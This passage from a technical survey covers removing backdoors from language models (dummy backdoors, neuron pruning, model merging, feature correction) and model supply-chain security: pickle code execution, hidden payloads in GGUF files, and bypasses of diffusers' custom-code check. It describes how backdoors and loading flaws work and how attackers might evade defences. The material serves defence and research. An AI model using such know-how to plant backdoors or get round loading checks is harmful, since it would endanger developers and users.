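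A 2024 method called BEEAR works this way, using one disturbance for many prompts. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests. When the trigger was a random string, the ASR fell from 84% to 8%, but the model became almost useless. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model marks out of ten, dropped from 5.30 to 1.59. When the trigger was a Shakespearean style, the ASR fell only from 93% to 59%.

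In Chen and colleagues' tests, BEEAR usually kept clean accuracy. It left an average attack success rate of 9% for attacks that edit the weights directly and 30% for attacks that use several triggers or a topic. Both research groups were comparing BEEAR with their own method, so they had less reason to look for its best settings.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and remove the trigger from the input. ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes words that make a sentence much less predictable to another language model. It would delete a stray "cf" from a film review, but it may also delete a rare word that matters to the meaning. In Zhao and colleagues' *Patronus* experiments, ONION lowered the attack success rate of one backdoor from 100% to 61% on film reviews, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.1% to 78.9%. ONION is also poorly suited to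 triggers that consist of a style or sentence structure, because there is no single odd word to delete.

CleanGen compares the probability that the suspect model gives each output token with the probability a second model gives it, and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours far more strongly. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of a backdoor that adds a line of code from 43% to 0% on the first Llama model. The results were worse for backdoors that cause harmful answers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report that CleanGen lowered the average attack success rate across five models only from 65% to 38%. The developer also has to keep the second model running, and that model must not share the backdoor. Because filters such as CleanGen leave the weights unchanged, the backdoor works again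 whenever someone runs the model without the filter.

### Balancing removal against accuracy

In its work on removal, the TrojAI programme aimed to disable the trigger with as little change in accuracy as possible, so that organisations could still use the repaired model. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's methods can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem and recommend combining several safeguards, including run-time filters and continuous monitoring.

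A single score for both aims can hide a poor result. Chen and colleagues use the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and the share of attacks that fail:

score = 2 × (1 − ASR) × accuracy / (1 − ASR + accuracy).

A model with 90% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% scores 85 out of 100, which is in the top band of the researchers' comparison. But for a coding agent that can send out passwords, a repair that lets one attack in five succeed has failed, so accuracy and ASR are more useful as separate numbers.

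### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Iwahana and colleagues start from the idea that different backdoors with the same purpose may use the same internal machinery. They measured how a trigger changes a layer's values:

change = average of [*h*(prompt with trigger) − *h*(prompt)].

They then compared the changes that different triggers caused. For two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types, such as a word and a style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may arise because all the triggers led to harmful answers.

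The defence has two steps:

1. The developer plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger. For this, the model trains on 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger, paired with harmful answers. Refusals of other harmful requests in the training data keep the model from becoming harmful in general.
2. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that contain the dummy trigger. If the unknown backdoor uses the same machinery, this should weaken it too.

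The researchers tested the defence on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure as the unknown triggers. The defence cut the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, leaving Llama's rate at 88% for the style trigger and 24% for the sentence structure. MT-Bench scores rose slightly for Llama but fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points for Mistral, about a tenth of its original score. The researchers describe this as no substantial degradation, which understates Mistral's decline.

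The developer has to know what the attacker wants, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A developer could plant dummies for many purposes, but a dummy is hard to design for a purpose nobody has thought of. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. They argue that such an attacker would find it difficult to prepare, because the developer adds the dummy after the model has been delivered, but they concede that the attacker could try to build a backdoor with very different internal changes.

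*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* suggests that the purposes do not always have to match. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six Qwen, Llama and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each had eight backdoors, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed the letter case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation. They then measured how well the other seven backdoors still worked.

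In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training without triggers did not suppress it. But the backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" kept an average attack success rate near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. A developer who tested only the French backdoor could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

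To explain the difference, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every component of the network, then added up the differences between two removals:

distance = sum over components of |change in removal A − change in removal B|.

Suppose removing the French backdoor changes three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The distance between the two sets of changes is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.1. If removing the "Bob" backdoor changes the components by 0, 0.6 and 0.1, its distance from the French one is 1.2. In the real models, a backdoor usually stayed active until the distance fell below some threshold, then quickly stopped working. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged about 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer cannot use this distance as a test, because calculating it for an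 unknown backdoor requires its trigger.

The similarity of the triggers may also have helped. All eight consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor had some effect on the French one. They warn that attackers could design backdoors whose internal changes are far from those made by common removals.

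Planting backdoors for defence can lower a model's performance even if the removal succeeds. Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 when the researchers planted the backdoors, and hardly changed during removal. They attribute the drop to the additional training text rather than the backdoors, but a developer who used the method in this way would need similar training. The planting took 50 steps and each removal took 20, together using about 290 million tokens.

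### Weakening the neurons that respond to a trigger

Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, tries to find the few neurons a backdoor depends on. It starts with the string "!!!" and replaces one token at a time, searching for a string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Then it compares each neuron's average activation with and without this string. If the difference is large enough, or if the activation changes sign and shifts far enough, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small number. This affects about 0.1% of the neurons.

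The researchers tested four published attacks on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The average ASR fell from 65.2% to 2.5% for the original triggers and to 2.9% for the strings the search found. Removal worked least well on Llama 2, where the ASR for the original triggers was still 10.5%. The models kept about 97% of their scores on ordinary tasks. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

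These results depend partly on information that a developer would lack. The search accepts a string only if it reaches 90% of the original trigger's attack success rate, which can't be measured without knowing that trigger. The paper also gives two values for the number that multiplies the weights, 0.01 in the list of settings and 0.1 in the discussion of the best value. The choice matters because very small values badly damaged normal performance.

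The strings that the search found had almost nothing in common with the original triggers. Some may be ordinary adversarial examples, since similar searches can find strings that make an untampered model answer harmful requests. But weakening the neurons they activated also disabled the original triggers, which suggests that the strings and triggers share part of a pathway. For three of the five models, ordinary safety fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR to about 3% or less, so a developer could try this simpler method first. It failed on the two Llama models, where more than half of the attacks still worked.

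### Diluting the suspect model

The *Lethe* method of Chen and colleagues merges the suspect with a clean model. The developer fine-tunes a trusted base model on a small clean dataset, by default 10% of the training data, and combines its weights with the suspect's. The simplest form is

new weights = *t* × clean weights + (1 − *t*) × suspect weights.

*Lethe* uses a curved version of this average by default. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each input to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

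Most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) comes from the merging. In one film-review test on Llama 2, the merging alone lowered the ASR from 100% to 8.9%, the definitions alone lowered it to 94.8%, and the two together lowered it to 6.6%. In the main tests on three models, the combination left an ASR of at most 6.6% for classification and 16% for conversations. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than three points, but it fell by 14 points in one DeepSeek conversation test.

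Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the merge and subtracts a clean model from the backdoored one beforehand. Across five models, the attack success rate was then 8.6% to 15.3% with *Lethe*, compared with 71% to 100% without it. In Llama 2, subtracting the clean model raised the success rate after *Lethe* from 3.1% to 15.3%. The researchers tested this with only one kind of attack on one task. An attacker could also train the backdoor to survive a range of merging coefficients, as in *BadMerging*.

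*Lethe* assumes that the developer has a trustworthy copy of the base model and suspects only the company that fine-tuned it. If the downloaded base already contains the flaw, the supposedly clean model inherits it, and the merge combines two copies of the same backdoor. The method is therefore better suited to a suspicious fine-tuned model from a well-known family than to a suspicious base.

### Correcting the features of triggered text

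*Patronus* targets backdoors that give any text with a trigger almost the same features. Zhao and colleagues search for several triggers at once, looking for words that make the features of different texts similar to each other but unlike the original features. The slowest version of the search took about an hour per model on average. It found at least 98.9% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. At 77%, a filter that blocks the recovered triggers would miss more than one of an attacker's six triggers on average.

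The developer can therefore also change the weights in one of two ways. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the recovered triggers to the developer's training examples while keeping the correct labels. Adversarial pre-training corrects the encoder before the developer adapts it to a task, by minimising

distance between triggered and clean features + λ × change in the clean features.

The researchers argue that this also disables triggers the search missed, because all of them lead to the same region of features.

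*Patronus* tests adversarial fine-tuning and adversarial pre-training on BERT with three backdoors and nine tasks. With adversarial fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor on film reviews fell from 99.6% to 10.2%, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. A model without a backdoor misclassified 8.0% of the same triggered reviews, so most of the remaining ASR was ordinary error. Adversarial pre-training did less well on some tasks. In offensive-language detection, the ASR was still 45.6%, compared with 30.9% for the model without a backdoor. The backdoors come from earlier attacks that were not designed to evade *Patronus*, so an attacker who knows about the defence might do better, perhaps by spreading the triggers over many regions of the feature space.

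| Source | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Three models, 7 to 8 billion weights | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% | Up to 0.6 points out of 10 |
| Bouger and colleagues | Six models, 1 to 8 billion | Near 100% for French in Llama 3.1 8B | From near 0% to near 100%, depending on the backdoor removed | Nearly 5 points for Qwen3 8B, mostly from planting |
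| Li and colleagues | Five models, 7 to 9 billion | 65% on average | 3% on average | About 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three models in the main tests, 1.5 to 7 billion | 5% to 100% | 0% to 16% | Usually under 3 points, once 14 |
| Zhao and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning | BERT | 11% to 100% | 0.3% to 35% | Up to 0.7 points |

The table does not rank the methods, because the tests used different attacks and definitions of success. For example, Iwahana and colleagues count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Li and colleagues also require the answer to be unsafe and to follow the harmful instruction.

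### How to tell whether removal worked

Researchers can enter the original trigger and count the attacks that still succeed. Even if none succeed in 99 requests, the number Iwahana and colleagues used, the true attack success rate could still be about 3%. Researchers should also compare the count with a clean model's, as in the *Patronus* tests.

Testing only the original trigger is not enough, since other inputs may activate the same backdoor. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 with the trigger "BadMagic", which worked on 70% of harmful requests, and "Magic" alone worked on 36%. Before Iwahana and colleagues planted the dummy backdoor in one of their Llama models, the dummy trigger already worked on 33% of requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. After the repair, a thorough test would therefore repeat the attack with shortened, reordered and reworded triggers.

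A repaired model may also still recognise the trigger. Li and colleagues examined a model's internal values after pruning and found that harmful requests with the trigger still followed a different path through the middle layers from the one that normally leads to a refusal, and the paths joined only near the end. The repair had blocked the harmful answer without making the model treat the trigger as ordinary text, so further training might reconnect the trigger to the harmful answer. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning the repaired model and a clean model on a few triggered examples. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, part of the original backdoor has survived.

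Fine-tuning the repaired model on clean data is a milder test. *Patronus* includes this step in its evaluation of adversarial pre-training, where the developer adapts the corrected encoder to a task before measuring the attack success rate. The low rates on most tasks suggest that fine-tuning did not bring the backdoor back. This result does not show whether the same is true of methods that only weaken neurons or merge weights.

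A developer who does not know the trigger can test a removal method by planting several backdoors with different purposes and kinds of trigger in a copy of the model, applying the method without using those triggers, and counting how many backdoors survive. A dummy backdoor that the method trained on directly is not a valid test, because the method may remove it without fully removing the unknown backdoor. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Llama tests, the dummy's attack success rate was 0% after removal, while the unknown backdoor still worked on 7% of requests.

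If a method removes all ten backdoors in a test, its failure rate on similar backdoors could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the real backdoor resembles the test ones, and an attacker who knows the method has a strong incentive to build one that does not.

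## Provenance checks and safe loading

Methods for detecting and removing backdoors depend on assumptions about the attack. A developer can also check simpler things about a component, such as who published it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether opening it can run code. These checks give more definite answers because they don't depend on a secret trigger. But an authentic, unchanged file that is safe to open can still contain a backdoor that its maker put there.

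### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows one by one to rebuild the object. Most instructions do simple things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But some import a function by name, and others call that function with values from the file. Models need such calls, for example to turn a long row of numbers back into a matrix. Without restrictions, the interpreter calls whatever function the file names, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer. The model may still work normally afterwards. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about the problem back to 2011.

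Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer format in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, a block of numbers such as a weight matrix. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. No part of the file can name a function to call, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. Each tensor must also start where the previous one ends. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with two bytes per weight takes up 33,554,432 bytes, so if it starts at byte 0 of the data, the next tensor must start at byte 33,554,432. According to Düzgün, the loader rejects any file whose listed tensors do not exactly fill the data section, so a program cannot be added at the end.

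The numbers in a safetensors file can still encode a backdoor or contain malware. In a 2021 experiment called EvilModel, researchers hid a malicious program in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Such a program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes safetensors as a robust way to verify embedded code. This is misleading because the format has no field for code and does not verify any.

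GGUF also stores data instead of Python instructions, but the programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to. They do not warn about anything after the last tensor, where the attackers of November 2026 hid their Windows program. C++ runtimes execute the chat template in a restricted engine without Python, so the template cannot run commands itself. Safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching formats does not protect against a malicious template.

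Sources disagree about whether attackers can insert code into ONNX, the exchange format mentioned earlier. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats that allow this. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, consider it unlikely because an ONNX model can use only a limited set of operations. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse ONNX in specific settings but that nobody has observed a real attack. ONNX is therefore much safer than pickle, though its safety depends on which operations are supported by the program running the model.

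Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors copy, but the pickle file often stays online after a conversion. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues included popular models of any age, so the lower figure does not show that pickle use fell. The pickle files in this newer sample came from publishers including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

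### Restricting what a file can load

A developer who has to open a pickle file can limit the functions it may call. PyTorch has had a restricted loader since version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6. The loader allows only a short list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need and rejects any file that calls others.

The list is too short for some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), the restricted loader would have rejected at least one model. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so many users have a reason to turn the restriction off. The text-analysis library Flair turns it off itself so that it can open its own models, and a user who calls Flair's loading function may never find out.

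PickleBall, a tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions its models should need, and blocks all others during loading. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. An attacker could still try to do harm by combining allowed functions, but that is much harder than calling any function they like.

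Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, inspects a model file before it is loaded. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses context to determine whether a suspicious call is part of rebuilding the model. It detected all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the collection themselves, so results may differ against attackers who know about DITTO.

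A model format that replaces pickle is still unsafe if its loader turns the file back into code. Digregorio and colleagues studied Keras and Skops, two libraries that describe a complete model in JSON, a text format, and advertise safe loading. They found six flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code. In the first Keras flaw, the loader did not check carefully enough which functions the description named. The Keras developers then limited the loader to trusted modules, but the researchers found functions inside Keras itself that an attacker could misuse. In Skops, the loader sometimes checked one part of the description and then acted on another. The developers of both libraries have fixed the reported flaws.

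The names of these settings can give users too much confidence. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading programs to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With Keras's "safe mode" off, 44 worried that the model might run code, but with it on, only 8 did. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. PyTorch's restricted loading raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample is small, but the misplaced trust in Keras is easy to understand. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for this kind of protection and called it "maybe a poor name".

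Most participants (39 of 53) also said a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable. But when the researchers uploaded test files in a format that none of the hub's scanners supported, two malicious files received the label "Safe". A developer should therefore check which scanners examined a file before relying on the label.

### The switch for custom code

Some models need Python code of their own, usually because they have an unusual architecture. Hugging Face's libraries run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Safetensors does not protect against malicious code here, because the code is in separate files.

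Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope and 100% on two small hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. A company that refused all custom code would therefore lose access to few models on Hugging Face, but some of them are important. The researchers cite DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open language models, as an example of a model that needs the option.

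Their search for known malware patterns in this code found no clear evidence of an attack. However, it covered only repositories created up to September 2025, a year before the fake Qwen2 models began installing cryptocurrency miners through the same mechanism.

Many developers misunderstand the option. Siddiq and colleagues examined more than 600 online discussions and found that some people thought it only let the library read information about the model. Others believed that choosing a particular version of a model also turned the option on. Some avoided the option by copying the model's code and editing it by hand, which lets them inspect the code but leaves them responsible for maintaining it.

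The hubs offer limited protection. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study with documented automatic malware scanning. Its verified badges confirm which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited the organisation's models. None of the five ran custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage code can do.

### How the check in diffusers failed

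The option protects users only if the library checks it every time it loads custom code. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has about seven million downloads a month and did not always check it. *FaceHugger*, by Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran, describes three flaws that let a model's custom code run even when the user had not allowed it.

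Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first stage downloaded the files and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not allowed. The second stage determined again which code the model needed, then ran it without repeating the check. An attacker could bypass the check by making the second stage find code that the first had missed.

| Flaw | What the check examined | What the second stage used | Severity out of 10 |
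|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Files that matched one rule for recognising custom code | Files that matched a different rule | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The settings at the time of the first request to the hub | The files at the time of a second request | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | The main repository, or nothing if the model was already on the user's computer | Code from another repository or from the user's computer | 8.8 |

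The second flaw was the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests, so an attacker could hardly target a particular user. But someone who controlled a popular repository could change it briefly from time to time and catch whoever happened to be downloading. If the user already had all the files, there was no second request and the attack failed.

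OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains the cause of the third flaw most clearly. The check was part of the download function, so it did not run when a model was loaded without calling that function. A developer who saved a model to disk and loaded it from there, perhaps as a precaution, got less protection.

Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the function that all custom code must pass through, wherever it comes from. Zaban and Shani give 30 April 2026 as the release date, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Zafran published its account on 27 July. None of these reports mentions a real attack that used the flaws.

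Zaban and Shani found a related problem in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user has allowed a model's custom code, some loading routes may fetch a newer version of that code than the one the library looked up first. The library prints a warning but runs the new code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

### Hashes and signatures

Checking a model's hash helps only if the developer has the correct hash to compare it with, and an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the hash listed there too. A digital signature avoids this problem because the attacker cannot produce a valid one without the publisher's private key.

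The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a scheme for signing models, which usually consist of many files. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest. They can use a long-term key of their own or Sigstore, a public service that links a short-lived key to a login, such as a company email address, and records the signature in a public log.
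3. The user's software checks the signature and whether the signer is the person or organisation the user expected.
4. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.

A signed manifest of file hashes can protect a model's chat template, tokenizer and custom code as well as its weights, as long as the publisher includes them all. If an attacker changes the chat template, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and updating the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

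A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with that key or login signed them. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, users could check for altered models themselves instead of relying on the hub's investigation. The signature does not prove that the files were harmless when the publisher signed them, because the creator of a backdoored encoder can sign it, and an honest company can sign a model without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data. The third step also matters because the person who uploaded the fake privacy filter could have signed it correctly under their own name.

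Quantising a model produces a new file with a different hash, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the quantised copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person's claim about which model they started from.

Hubs have done little to make such checks routine. Siddiq and colleagues recommend mandatory integrity and provenance checks. The safeguards they list for the five hubs include scans, badges and warnings, but no model signatures.

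### Exact versions, bills of materials and ancestry

Hugging Face keeps every version of a repository, each under its own long identifier. A program that does not specify a version gets the latest one, which may have changed since the developer tested the model. A developer can pin a version by giving its full identifier, so that the program always loads the same files. A developer who had pinned one of the Mir2k models early enough would have kept its clean template, but also the program hidden in the file.

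Pinning a model does not pin everything its code may download. Siddiq and colleagues ran an automatic checker on the custom code on Hugging Face, and it reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub, a warning meant for downloads without a fixed version. Pinning also preserves old flaws, so a developer has to review pinned versions whenever a new flaw becomes public. For example, someone who had pinned diffusers to version 0.37.1 would still have all three flaws.

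That review is easier with a bill of materials, a list of everything a system contains. For an AI system, it should name the base model, adapters, tokenizer, template, training data and libraries, with exact versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, also have fields for AI models. Such a list is mainly useful after somebody has found a flaw by other means, when a company with fifty AI systems needs to know which of them contain the affected component.

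A record of which models a model was built from helps users tell whether a newly discovered flaw may affect them. If somebody discovered a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, for example, users of Composer 2 would need to know that their model descends from it. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the base model on a model's page, but they enter this information themselves and may leave it out or get it wrong.

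Counts of Qwen derivatives differ widely, which suggests that these records may be incomplete. Some models whose only link to Qwen is a tag may not be derived from it, and others may be derived from it without a proper record. If a flaw appeared in Qwen, nobody could use these records to produce a complete list of affected models.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and against attacks on training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The article therefore covers both backdoors in a downloaded encoder and weaknesses that nobody planted. It does not require a particular method, such as signatures or a safe file format,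 and the words "where appropriate" leave providers considerable room for judgement.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

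The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack occurs, and it treats poisoned models as a supply-chain risk. The taxonomy is voluntary and gives developers and regulators common terms for describing attacks, rather than requirements for companies to comply with.

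### Which defence works against which flaw

The table applies these defences to the three kinds of flaw, and to load-time attacks, which several of them mainly address.

| Defence | Flaw planted in the weights | Flaw planted elsewhere, such as in a template | Flaw nobody planted | Load-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | No | No | No | Yes, for the weight file |
| Restricted pickle loading | No | No | No | Mostly |
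| Refusing custom code | No | Only in the model's own code | No | Yes, for that code, if the library's check works |
| Valid signature from the expected publisher | Only if someone added it after signing | Only if someone added it after signing | No | Only if someone added it after signing |
| Pinned version | Only against later changes | Only against later changes | No | Only against later changes |
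| Bill of materials and ancestry record | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems | Helps find affected systems |

Suppose a small company wants to run an eight-billion-parameter chat model on its own computer. On Hugging Face, it finds a GGUF copy of a well-known developer's model that a volunteer has quantised. The format protects the company from pickle attacks. Pinning the version and recording the hash would protect it from later changes, and a signature could confirm that the file comes from the volunteer. None of these measures shows whether the file was harmless when the volunteer uploaded it.

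The company should therefore compare the chat template with the original developer's and look for unread data at the end of the file. If the last tensor ends at byte 4,500,000,000 but the file is 4,500,500,000 bytes long, someone has added 500,000 bytes that the model does not use. The company should not run the file until it knows what they are.

The company could also avoid depending on the volunteer by downloading the original weights as safetensors and quantising them itself. At two bytes per weight, the download would be about 16 gigabytes instead of 4.5, but removing one unknown person from the process is worth the larger download. The company would still have to test the quantised copy, in case the original weights contain a backdoor that quantisation activates. An ordinary backdoor in the original weights would pass every check in the table. To limit the damage it could do, the company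 could deny the model access to passwords and the command line unless the model's work requires them.
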